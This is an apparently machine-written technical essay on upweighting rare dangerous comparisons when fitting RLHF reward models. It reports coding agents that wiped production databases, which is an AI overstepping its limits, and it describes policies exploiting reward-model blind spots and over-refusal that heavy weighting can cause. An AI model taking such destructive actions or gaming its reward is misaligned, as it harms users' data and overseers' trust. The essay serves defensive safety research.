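# Weighting rare catastrophic comparisons when fitting reward models from preferences

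## How reward models learn from comparisons, and where dangerous ones fit in

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response with a single number. Developers of large language models use these scores late in training to improve a model that already writes fluent answers. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers collect judgments of which of two answers is better and fit the reward model to them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A small number of the judgments concern behaviour that could do severe harm, and the usual training method gives each of these the same weight as a judgment about tone or length.

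Training now uses other sources of reward alongside reward models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two: automatic checks against a known solution, which suit mathematics and code, and rubrics, which give a language model explicit criteria for assessing quality. Preference judgments remain the natural choice where answers aren't simply right or wrong.

### From judgments to scores

A comparison consists of one prompt, two responses and a label marking which response the judge preferred. The judge can be a person or a language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system in which a language model judged harmlessness and people judged helpfulness.

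*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes in detail how the company collected comparisons from people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt produced 6 to 36. Two contractors judging the same pair agreed about 73% of the time.

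Many collection forms also record how much better the preferred response is. An early Anthropic form used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". But Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

To get from labels to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The reward gap is the score of one response minus the score of the other, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the gap fixes the probability of the label:

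P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 into 88% and a gap of 4 into 98%. If all of OpenAI's pairs had been equally contested, agreement of 73% would mean that each contractor had about an 84% chance of picking the more popular response, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves every probability unchanged. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it by shifting the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

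Fitting the model means choosing the network's parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, over all comparisons, the average of

−log σ(d)

where d is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. In code this takes one line. The network is usually an existing language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book gives a single pass through the data as the most common practice, because further passes tend to overfit.

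The expected value of this loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%. Predicting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.764 for an overconfident 0.9 and 0.693 for a noncommittal 0.5. Similarly, if 70% of judges prefer response A to response B, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether A merely has a better opening sentence or B contains instructions for a nerve agent, because it measures agreement among judges, not harm.

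### How the gradient shrinks as the gap grows

Each training step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. How much one comparison contributes to that change depends on the derivative of its loss. The derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d is σ(d) − 1, and its magnitude, 1 − σ(d), is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong label.

| Reward gap d | Probability given to the observed label | Loss | Size of the derivative |
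|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A comparison that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 4 affects training about one twenty-eighth as strongly as one with a gap of zero. This is mostly desirable, because training effort moves away from pairs that the model already ranks correctly. But the derivative never exceeds 1, so a dangerous comparison that the model gets badly wrong has at most twice the effect of a comparison about tone with a gap of zero.

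The full gradient is σ(d) − 1 multiplied by a second factor, the gradient of the gap with respect to the parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that this second factor grows with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. They grouped pairs by prediction error, so that the first factor was nearly constant within each group, and still found larger gradients for pairs that lay further apart. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, safety pairs lay much further apart than reasoning pairs. One of their examples suggests that this is because a refusal looks nothing like an answer that complies with a harmful request, while a correct program and a subtly broken one are almost the same text.

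Comparisons therefore differ in influence even when each is counted once. Chat refusals may get somewhat more than their share. Two records of an agent's work that differ only in a single destructive command probably resemble the reasoning pairs, and would get less.

### What happens to the scores afterwards

Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to train the policy, the model that produces responses. In OpenAI's set-up the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty holds the policy close to its starting point. Leaving out an optional term that preserves general language skills, training maximises the average of

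r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the policy, π₀ is the same model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The policy that maximises this formula multiplies the original odds between any two responses to a prompt by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their reward scores. An error in those scores therefore changes the policy's behaviour. If β = 0.5 and the reward model wrongly scores a dangerous response 2 points above a safe one, the odds of the dangerous response rise by a factor of e^4, about 55. If the original model produced one dangerous response for every 10,000 safe ones, the new policy would produce one for roughly every 180. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves towards it.

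Developers also use reward models to select training data and to pick the best of several candidate responses while a user waits, as Zhong and colleagues describe. In the latter case, misranking a pair does harm more directly because the system picks the wrong response.

### What counts as a dangerous comparison

A dangerous comparison is one in which at least one response involves behaviour that could cause severe harm. Two examples mark out the range.

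In the first comparison, a user asks a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon. One response gives a workable procedure, while the other declines and explains in general terms why such weapons are so lethal.

In the second, a user asks a coding agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, to repair a faulty database. One response wipes and rebuilds the database without checking which one it has connected to, and so erases the production database, which holds live customer data. The other checks first and asks for confirmation. Similar cases have happened. In April, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor had deleted a company's database in nine seconds. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that Claude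 Opus 5 had destroyed a database after confusing the production environment with the test environment, and that only part of the data was recovered from backups.

Whether a comparison is dangerous depends on the responses, not the topic, so two polite refusals to the chemical weapons question do not make a dangerous comparison. It also depends on context. The command that ruins a production database is routine on a test copy, so a judge who sees only the command cannot tell whether the comparison is dangerous. Someone also has to set a threshold for "severe" before any weighting can begin.

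Ordinary preference data contain few dangerous comparisons, because each one needs a prompt that could lead to severe harm and a model that gives a harmful response, and both are uncommon. The InstructGPT data illustrate this. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models and were everyday requests, with 45.6% asking for a piece of text, 12.4% asking open questions and 11.2% asking for ideas. The responses came mostly from models that OpenAI had already trained on good examples.

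Even when such pairs turn up, their labels need care. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers prioritised helpfulness to the user when judging training data, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Under the training rule, a label on a harmful request can favour the response that complies. OpenAI also had labelers mark outputs as "potentially harmful" for a time, but stopped because this required too much guesswork about how people would use the output. A developer who wants to weight dangerous comparisons must first solve the same problem of identifying harmful outputs, since adding weight to a wrong label strengthens the error.

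### A rare kind of pair, not a rare label

Much of the large statistical literature on rare events is about classification. In a typical problem, 200 of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent. A classifier that labels every payment "not fraud" is right 99.8% of the time but catches no fraud. Giving the fraudulent payments extra weight raises the predicted probability of fraud for all payments, so more of them cross the threshold for an alarm.

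Neither label in a comparison marks a fixed class the way "fraud" does in fraud detection. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, explains why. The pair (A, B) with the label "first response preferred" is the same observation as the pair (B, A) with the label "second response preferred". Swapping the responses flips both the label and the sign of the gap between their rewards, so the loss doesn't change. Which label counts as positive therefore depends only on the order in which the responses are listed.

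The familiar failure of the fraud classifier therefore cannot occur in the same form. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a gap of zero on every pair, and does no better than chance on common and rare pairs alike. The familiar remedy changes too. A constant added to all scores cancels out of the gap, so there is no general level for a weight to push up. Suppose a share p of judges prefer A to B, and a developer gives this pair the weight w. Its expected loss is

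w × [ −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) ]

where d is now the score of A minus the score of B. The w stands in front of both terms, and the minimum stays at d = log(p/(1 − p)) whatever its value. The weight comes into play when the network cannot fit every comparison well, or has not yet done so, and the fit to some must suffer for the sake of others.

Dangerous comparisons are therefore a rare region of the data. Results on rare classes need translating before they apply here, and work on under-represented groups or on differences between training data and real use is often a closer match. The content of the responses can reintroduce an asymmetry. When one response is dangerous and the other safe, it makes sense to ask whether the safe one won and to weight the two outcomes differently. This label-dependent weight multiplies only one of the two terms above, and it does move the minimum.

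### The weighted loss and a running example

Giving some comparisons more influence takes one change to the loss. Each comparison i gets a weight w_i, and training minimises

L = Σ w_i × ( −log σ(d_i) )

Equal weighting sets every w_i to 1. Only the ratios between weights matter, except that their overall scale affects the size of the training steps.

Researchers already weight comparisons unequally. OpenAI divided the loss for each prompt by its number of comparisons, so a pair from a list of nine responses counted one sixth as much as a pair from a list of four. Xie and colleagues use the weighted form above, with larger weights for pairs whose representations are close together, and report gains of over 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench. Their weights correct for distance, not danger, but the result shows that weighting individual pairs can change what a reward model learns.

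The examples from here on use an invented data set of 100,000 comparisons, of which 200 (0.2%) are dangerous. Unless stated otherwise, each dangerous comparison comes from a different prompt. That assumption is generous, because just six ranked lists of nine responses would yield 216 closely related comparisons.

Suppose that partway through training the model ranks the 99,800 ordinary comparisons correctly with a gap of 2, and all 200 dangerous ones wrongly with a gap of −4. By the table above, the derivatives total about 11,900 in size for the ordinary comparisons and about 196 for the dangerous ones. The dangerous comparisons supply 1.6% of the combined total, even though the model gets every one of them wrong. Giving each of them a weight of 10, an arbitrary choice, raises their share to about 14%. These shares give only a rough idea of influence, because they leave out the second factor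 in the gradient, and gradients from different comparisons can reinforce or cancel one another.

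## Finding out whether equal weighting neglects the dangerous comparisons

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Suppose the model in the running example ranks 75% of the ordinary comparisons correctly, which is realistic given how often OpenAI's contractors disagreed with one another. Its overall accuracy is then 75.05% if it ranks all 200 dangerous comparisons correctly and 74.85% if it ranks them all wrongly, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. On a test set of 5,000 comparisons, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, three times that difference.

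Selecting reward models by overall accuracy can favour the worse one. A version that gets 201 more ordinary comparisons right than another, but gets all 200 dangerous ones wrong, still has the higher accuracy.

Average loss is a little more sensitive, because a confident mistake produces a large loss. A dangerous comparison with a gap of −4 has a loss of 4.02. An ordinary comparison on which judges split 75 to 25 has an expected loss of about 0.56, even if the model predicts the split exactly. Getting all 200 dangerous comparisons wrong by this much raises the average loss from 0.561 to 0.569, or 1.4%. A developer could easily attribute a change of that size to the learning rate or the random seed.

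### How a small average error becomes a large loss

The damage from neglecting dangerous comparisons shows up once a policy trains on the reward model's scores. A policy's regret is the gap between the value it achieves and the best value it could have achieved. Low average error in the reward model does not guarantee low regret.

A reward model can meet any target error rate above zero while ranking every dangerous comparison wrongly, as long as those comparisons make up a smaller share of the data than the target rate. Suppose such a model scores the dangerous response 4 points above the safe one, instead of 2 as in the earlier example, and we train a policy on it with the same β of 0.5 and starting odds of 1 to 10,000. The dangerous response then makes up 23% of the optimal policy's answers to those prompts. Halving β raises this to 99.9%.

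The regret from these prompts is roughly

(share of such prompts in use) × (probability of the dangerous response) × (harm it does)

The reward model's error rate doesn't limit any of these factors. Such prompts may be more common in use than in the training data, the probability depends on β and the original policy, and the loss doesn't include the harm. The error rate provides a guarantee only when it is so low that the model must rank the dangerous comparisons correctly. In the running example, accuracy would have to exceed 99.8% to guarantee that the model ranks even one of the 200 correctly. Judges ordinarily disagree too often for accuracy to get near that level.

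This is a worst case that real training may not reach. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which reward errors change the outcome of policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. A wrong score on a response that the policy almost never gives has little effect, because the response's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by its probability. A wrong score is also usually harmless while it stays below the policy's average score on that prompt, because training then lowers the response's probability.

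How rare is rare enough? For the first of these results, their proof asks for an initial probability of at most

2α / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

where α is the change in the policy that one is prepared to ignore, Δ is the largest error in the reward, B is the length of the longest feature vector and T is the training time. Setting B and T to 1, Δ to its maximum of 2 and α to 1% gives about one in 2.2 million. A dangerous response that appears once in 10,000 answers is well outside the guarantee, which also weakens exponentially as training continues. It may still do no harm in practice, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary. But α measures how much probability moves, not what it moves to, and a 1% change is no small matter if the 1% consists of erased databases.

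A comparison can also be rare in the data because its prompt is rare, even if the dangerous response to that prompt is common. For example, a coding agent might seldom encounter a faulty production database but wipe it one time in five when it does.

Shang and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts improvement in the policy trained with it. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the truth. Even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors they considered harmless under their theory, its correlation with policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so overall accuracy is a weak guide even to average quality.

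### When the weight makes no difference

All this shows that neglect could go unnoticed, but not that equal weighting causes it. In one important case, equal weighting does not cause neglect.

A pair's weight does not change the ideal gap between its two scores. Let p be the share of judges who prefer the safe response, d the safe response's score minus the dangerous response's, and w the weight. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to d is w × [σ(d) − p], which is zero exactly when σ(d) = p, so the ideal gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The weight multiplies the derivative but doesn't change where it is zero. The second derivative, w × σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)), is always positive, so there is no other minimum. If 95% of judges prefer the safe response, the ideal gap is 2.94 whether the weight is 1 or 1,000.

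The same is true of a whole data set if the model can set every gap independently. Each term of the weighted sum then reaches its own minimum, so the weights don't affect the solution.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proved a stronger result. In covariate shift, training data and real use contain different mixes of inputs, but the probability of each label given the input is the same. Dangerous comparisons fit this description when they are rarer in the data than in the situations that matter. If the family of models contains the true probabilities, no method can beat unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

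Their error bound also shows what weighting cannot supply. It is proportional to

Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training comparisons, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training mix and for real use. These matrices measure how much a typical comparison reveals about each parameter. Suppose that k parameters affect only dangerous comparisons, which make up 0.2% of the training data, and that one cares only about performance on them. The trace is then k/0.002, and dividing by 100,000 leaves k/200. The precision is what 200 comparisons can provide, and the other 99,800 add nothing.

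Reward models satisfy the conditions of the theorem only loosely. The theorem requires a loss with a single minimum and a number of comparisons above a threshold that grows with the number of parameters, but a reward model may have billions of parameters and be fitted to only 100,000 comparisons. Ge and colleagues argue that large networks are flexible enough for the model family to come close to containing the truth. For families that do not contain it, they prove that weighted fitting is optimal in certain worst cases, provided there is a limit on how many times more common any input is in use than in training.

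### What forces a trade-off

Weights start to matter when improving the fit to some comparisons worsens the fit to others. Limited capacity is the plainest cause. Imagine a crude reward model that can detect only one difference between two responses: one complies fully with the request and the other holds back. Suppose 1,000 ordinary comparisons differ in this way, and 80% of their labels favour full compliance. The 200 dangerous comparisons differ in the same way, but only 5% of their labels favour it. The model has to use one gap for all of them, and the best fit sets the predicted probability of preferring full compliance to the weighted average

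(800 + 10w) / (1,000 + 200w)

where w is the weight on each dangerous comparison. Equal weighting gives 67.5%, a gap of 0.73 in favour of complying, so the model ranks the typical dangerous comparison wrongly. The prediction reaches 50% at a weight of about 3.3. A weight of 10 brings it down to 30%, and the model now prefers holding back everywhere, including on the ordinary requests where four labels in five favour a full answer. The weight has replaced one error with another, over-refusal.

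A model that could also detect danger would use a gap of 1.39 in favour of complying on ordinary requests and 2.94 against complying on dangerous ones, whatever the weight.

Regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, creates a similar conflict. Suppose a single parameter sets the gap for all 200 dangerous comparisons, 95% of the labels favour the safe response, and training adds a penalty of 50d² to the summed loss. Equal weighting then gives a gap of about 0.6, and a weight of 10 gives about 1.8, compared with the ideal 2.94. The same penalty would barely affect a parameter supported by 99,800 comparisons. Regularisation therefore affects rare kinds of comparison most, and giving them more weight offsets part of this effect.

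Early stopping has much the same effect. If two groups of comparisons share no parameters and start from the same gap, plain gradient descent initially moves the gap for a group of 200 at 1/499 of the speed for a group of 99,800. Meanwhile, what the network learns from ordinary comparisons may help or hinder it on the dangerous ones. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights influence deep networks early in training, but that this influence fades once the network separates the training data. Reward models are usually trained for a single pass through the data, so training may well end while the weights still matter.

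When a network has only a few examples of a rare comparison, it tends to fill the gaps with patterns from the common comparisons, such as favoring direct answers. Extra weight can make the network fit the 200 examples more closely, but it adds no new ones.

### Evidence from reward models

Reward models neglect rare groups in at least one well-measured case. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy for users with common and uncommon tastes. In DSP, one of its two data sets, two preference types together covered 85% of users and three others covered 5% each. A standard reward model ranked 78.76% of comparisons correctly for the majority and 31.47% for the minority, a gap obscured by its overall accuracy of 71.67%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was applying majority taste to people who often wanted the opposite. In the second data set, Personal-LLM, accuracy was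 87.88% for the majority and 56.67% for the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support.

P-RLHF, which gives the reward model a learned representation of each user, removed most of the shortfall in DSP without any weighting, raising minority accuracy to 69.67%. Adding extra weight on minority users raised it further to 72.73%, but majority accuracy fell from 78.40% to 76.38%. On Personal-LLM, the same weighting raised minority accuracy by 3 points without lowering majority accuracy. Personalisation alone does not reliably fix the shortfall, however, since two other methods of representing users left minority accuracy in DSP between 30% and 34%.

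Zhao and colleagues also continued training on the minority's comparisons alone, which is equivalent to giving the majority's comparisons zero weight. Minority accuracy in DSP rose to 82.73%, but majority accuracy fell to 49.41%. The data evidently contained enough information to predict the minority's preferences well, but the model had no good way to predict both groups' preferences at once.

This resembles the crude model above, where one gap had to fit two groups with opposite labels. Dangerous comparisons should be easier, because the danger is often visible in the request or the response, whereas a response contains no information about which user will read it.

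Another experiment suggests that agreement among users can protect a safety preference from imbalance in the preference data. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) simulated users with different goals but the same safety rules, and let one group supply ten times as much data as the others. In one task the majority wanted a ball to stay at speed 0, a minority wanted speed 5, and everyone wanted it to stay within two boundaries. The learned reward still scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it overrated runs that matched the majority's goal.

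Lin and Brown prove when each of these things happens. If the penalty for an unsafe action is larger than anything a user could gain over the rest of the run, every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Given unlimited data, the reward model learns that order whatever the mix of users. Where users disagree, a large enough majority settles the whole ranking. The majority's share of the data has to exceed

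(M − 1) / (N + M)

where M is the number of possible runs and N is the smallest number of runs that the majority ranks between any two disputed ones. With 100 runs and N = 20, a majority of 82.5% is enough.

This is encouraging but indirect evidence about dangerous comparisons. The imbalance was between users' goals rather than between ordinary and dangerous behaviour. Lin and Brown took their runs from agents trained with and without the safety rules, so there were probably many pairs of safe and unsafe runs. A reward model trained with 200 dangerous comparisons is also far from having unlimited data.

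Reward models' results by category give more direct evidence about safety. *ARES* (2026) reports a reward model whose accuracy on DoNotAnswer, a part of RewardBench with adversarial requests, rose from 78.7% to 94.8% after its developers added targeted safety data and retrained it. Its results on chat and reasoning changed by less than 0.5%. The model could gain 16 points on these requests and hold its level elsewhere, so it had enough capacity. Before retraining, it more likely lacked suitable examples, and giving the old ones more weight might have achieved much less.

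Measured safety also depends on the choice of test. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which checks how well reward models perform when their inputs change in realistic ways, found widespread weaknesses on the safety parts of both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. For some models, the total measured risk was several times higher on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench. A single "safety accuracy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests were tested.

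None of these experiments isolates equal weighting as the cause of errors on dangerous comparisons. Liu (2025) argues in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* that reward models develop blind spots for rare inputs and that policies exploit them, but supports this with a hypothesis about the network's internal circuits and a theoretical bound, not experiments. Direct evidence on truly catastrophic cases is missing. To get it, someone would have to hold the model and label quality fixed, vary the share of dangerous comparisons from, say, 10% down to 0.2%, train with several weights at each share, and measure both how well the reward model ranks dangerous pairs and how the resulting policy behaves. Until then, the claim that equal weighting neglects catastrophic comparisons is a reasonable inference from theory and related cases.

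### Labels that carry no information about safety

Extra weight helps only if the labels favour the safer response. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether clinicians' choices do. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind choices between answers from 13 language models. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content. The ratings were complete for 5,168 comparisons, so the researchers could check each of those votes against the same clinician's scores.

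| Criterion | Preferred answer rated worse | Preferred answer rated no better (includes worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

Clinicians voted for the answer they rated safer in 54% of comparisons and for the less safe one in 4%. They rated the two answers equally safe in the other 42%. When their safety ratings differed, the safer answer won about 93% of the time. The ties are the problem, because those votes have to reflect something other than harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness explained votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.588 against 0.551. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere explained almost nothing.

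Weighting cannot fix this. If 200 comparisons had labels in these proportions, 108 would favour the safer response, 8 would favour the less safe one, and 84 would carry no information about which is safer. A weight of 10 makes these equivalent to 1,080, 80 and 840, which are in the same proportions, and a reward model fitted to the ties learns to favour longer answers more strongly. More votes on the same pairs would not help either, as Elhassan and colleagues point out, because they would only measure the same mixture of motives more precisely.

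Some of the ties may hide differences too small to show up on a five-point scale. Harmful answers are also common in the field the study covers, where clinicians gave the most preferred model a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. The study therefore provides evidence about what votes measure, but not about what happens when dangerous comparisons are rare.

Other labels are wrong from a safety point of view. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines which features predict votes in seven preference data sets. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A developer who merges the two data sets, as many do, trains on contradictory labels. Giving LMArena's harmful examples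 ten times the weight would teach the reward model to favour compliance more strongly. Movva and colleagues relabelled them instead, which improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance.

Even correctly labeled comparisons may not show the reward model a choice between a safe response and an unsafe one. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected comparisons specifically for safety and sorted them by the safety of each response. Both responses were safe in 47% of cases and both were unsafe in 35%. In only 18% was the preferred response safe and the other unsafe. If 200 dangerous comparisons, each with at least one unsafe response, split in the same proportions, about 132 would pair two unsafe responses and only about 68 would pair a safe response with an unsafe one.

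### A diagnostic procedure

A developer who suspects neglect can look for it before choosing any weights. The first step is to tag each comparison with the kind of hazard, such as weapons advice or destructive commands, and with whether one response, both, or neither is dangerous. The tagger should judge each response's harm separately and without seeing the preference label, since the label may disagree with the harm judgments. It also helps to record the prompt, the annotator and the data source.

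Movva and colleagues' method can suggest tags that nobody thought of. It trains a small network called a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two responses' text embeddings, and a language model then describes each feature the network finds. This gave 32 candidate features per data set, and the ones the paper highlights mostly occur in several percent of comparisons. A kind of comparison that makes up 0.2% of the data would probably not get its own feature, so someone still has to define the rarest hazards and search for them.

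The next step is to compute the numbers of comparisons and distinct prompts, the accuracy and the average loss for each tag, on both the training data and held-out data. All comparisons from one prompt should go on the same side of the split, or the held-out figures will look too good. The held-out figures for dangerous comparisons will still have wide confidence intervals, because there are so few such comparisons.

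Raw losses are misleading when judges agree more about some kinds of comparison than others. Suppose judges split 75 to 25 on ordinary comparisons and 95 to 5 on dangerous ones. The lowest expected loss any model can reach is then 0.562 on the ordinary comparisons and 0.199 on the dangerous ones. A reward model with losses of 0.57 and 0.45 is close to the minimum on ordinary comparisons but has more than twice the minimum loss on dangerous ones, even though its raw loss is lower there. Having several judges label a sample of each kind gives an estimate of the minimum, which can be subtracted from the model's loss to get a more useful measure.

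Three further checks separate the possible causes:

- Ask experts to judge a sample of the dangerous comparisons again, with harm as an explicit question. This shows whether the original labels deserve to count at all.
- Continue training a copy of the model on the dangerous comparisons alone, as Zhao and colleagues did with their minority users. If the copy does much better on held-out dangerous comparisons, the data were sufficient and the joint model was sacrificing them.
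- Train on 50, 100 and 200 of the dangerous comparisons and plot the held-out loss. A curve that is still falling steeply at 200 means that more examples would help.

The results usually fall into one of these patterns:

| Training fit on dangerous comparisons | Held-out accuracy on them | Experts uphold the labels | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Yes | Too few comparisons | Collect more, from new prompts |
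| Good | Good against the original labels, poor against the experts' | No | Bad labels | Relabel before weighting |
| Poor | Poor | Yes, and a copy trained on them alone does well | Limited capacity, regularisation or early stopping | Weight them, use a larger model or train longer |
| Poor | Poor | Yes, but a copy trained on them alone also does badly | The model's input lacks something the judges knew | Add the missing context |

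The database case belongs in the last row if the judges knew the command ran on the production system but the reward model receives only the command.

Training a larger model can distinguish between the causes in the third row, which need different remedies. If the larger model fits both ordinary and dangerous comparisons under equal weighting, with the same regularisation and number of passes, the original model lacked capacity. If it shows the same shortfall, the next step is to try a weaker penalty or a second pass through the data. It is also worth trying a weight of 3 or 10 on the dangerous comparisons in these runs. If the held-out loss on dangerous comparisons falls and the loss on ordinary ones rises only slightly, equal weighting was doing harm that a larger weight can reduce.

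## Setting the size of the weights

Trial weights of 3 or 10 can show that weighting helps, but they are guesses. To choose a weight on principle, a developer has to know what problem the weight is meant to correct. Dangerous comparisons may be rarer in the training data than in the situations the model will face, a mistake on them may do more harm than a mistake on other comparisons, or both.

In practice, a single weight often reflects both how serious a mistake would be and how rare the case is. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies a chest X-ray classifier whose loss gives pneumonia cases 99 times the weight of others. The paper notes that such a weight could stand for the danger of missing a case, the shortage of cases in the data, or both. Margineantu's *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?* argues that when some classes are rare,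 the main problem is usually the cost of mistakes on them.

### Frequency weights and cost weights

A frequency weight corrects the mix of the data. It is the probability of a kind of comparison in use divided by its probability in the training data. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the short calculation behind it. When the weighted loss is averaged over the training data, the data probability cancels:

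Σ P_data(x) × [P_use(x) / P_data(x)] × loss(x) = Σ P_use(x) × loss(x)

Suppose dangerous comparisons make up 0.2% of the training data in the running example but 1% of the comparisons that matter in use. The dangerous comparisons then get a frequency weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and the ordinary ones get 99/99.8, or about 0.99.

A cost weight is proportional to the harm done when the reward model ranks a comparison wrongly. If a wrong ranking does 20 times as much harm on a dangerous comparison as on an ordinary one, the cost weight is 20.

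The expected harm in use is the sum, over all kinds of comparison, of P_use (the comparison's probability in use) × the chance of a wrong ranking × the harm. Rewriting that sum as an average over the training data, where the comparison has probability P_data, gives each comparison a weight of P_use/P_data × harm, so the two weights multiply. Here the product is 100, which gives the 200 dangerous comparisons a total weight of 20,000 against 99,000 for the ordinary ones and raises their share of the total from 0.2% to 17%. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, state the equivalent rule for classifiers: doubling the share of a class has the same effect as doubling the penalty for misclassifying it.

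Working out the two weights separately is still useful, because the frequency weight can be less than 1. Suppose specialists wrote most of the dangerous prompts to provoke bad behaviour, and only 0.01% of real use resembles them. Dangerous comparisons are then even rarer in use than in the data, and their frequency weight is 0.05. Only the cost weight can justify upweighting them. If it is 1,000, the product of the two weights is 50.

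Estimating frequency and harm separately also helps to avoid double counting. The yearly damage from wiped databases already reflects how often agents wipe them, so multiplying it by a frequency weight counts frequency twice. The harm weight should therefore be based on the harm per mistake.

For a reward model, "in use" mostly means the responses that the policy writes during its own training, and these change as training proceeds. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weighted each comparison by how much likelier its two responses had become:

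w = [π(A) × π(B)] / [π₀(A) × π₀(B)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the original one. They trained a policy, refitted the reward model with these weights on the old comparisons, and trained the policy further. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% with standard PPO to 71.4% after one such correction and 73.6% after two. A larger reward model acted as the judge.

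These gains came from weights that varied very little. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the raw ratios can be extremely large or small. Ackermann and colleagues narrowed this range partly by raising the ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Their results therefore don't support a weight of 100.

A single frequency weight for a whole kind of comparison is coarser but steadier, since it needs only two proportions. The developer can estimate one of them, the share in use, by tagging a random sample of comparisons between the policy's own responses. If the true share is 1%, a sample of 5,000 will contain about 50 dangerous comparisons, enough to estimate the share to within about 30% of its true value.

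### Costs and decision thresholds

The standard treatment of unequal mistakes comes from classification. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table that gives the cost of each prediction under each true class, and chooses the prediction with the lowest expected cost. If correct predictions cost nothing, the rule for two classes is to predict "positive" whenever its probability is at least

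p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. It can be right to act as if the less probable class were the true one.

Many learning algorithms use a fixed threshold of 50%. Elkan proved that multiplying the number or weight of the negative examples by p*/(1 − p*) makes such an algorithm produce the same decisions as a threshold of p*. For the value of p* above, this factor is C_FP/C_FN, or 1/20. Giving the positive examples a weight of 20 instead has the same effect, because only the ratio of the two weights matters.

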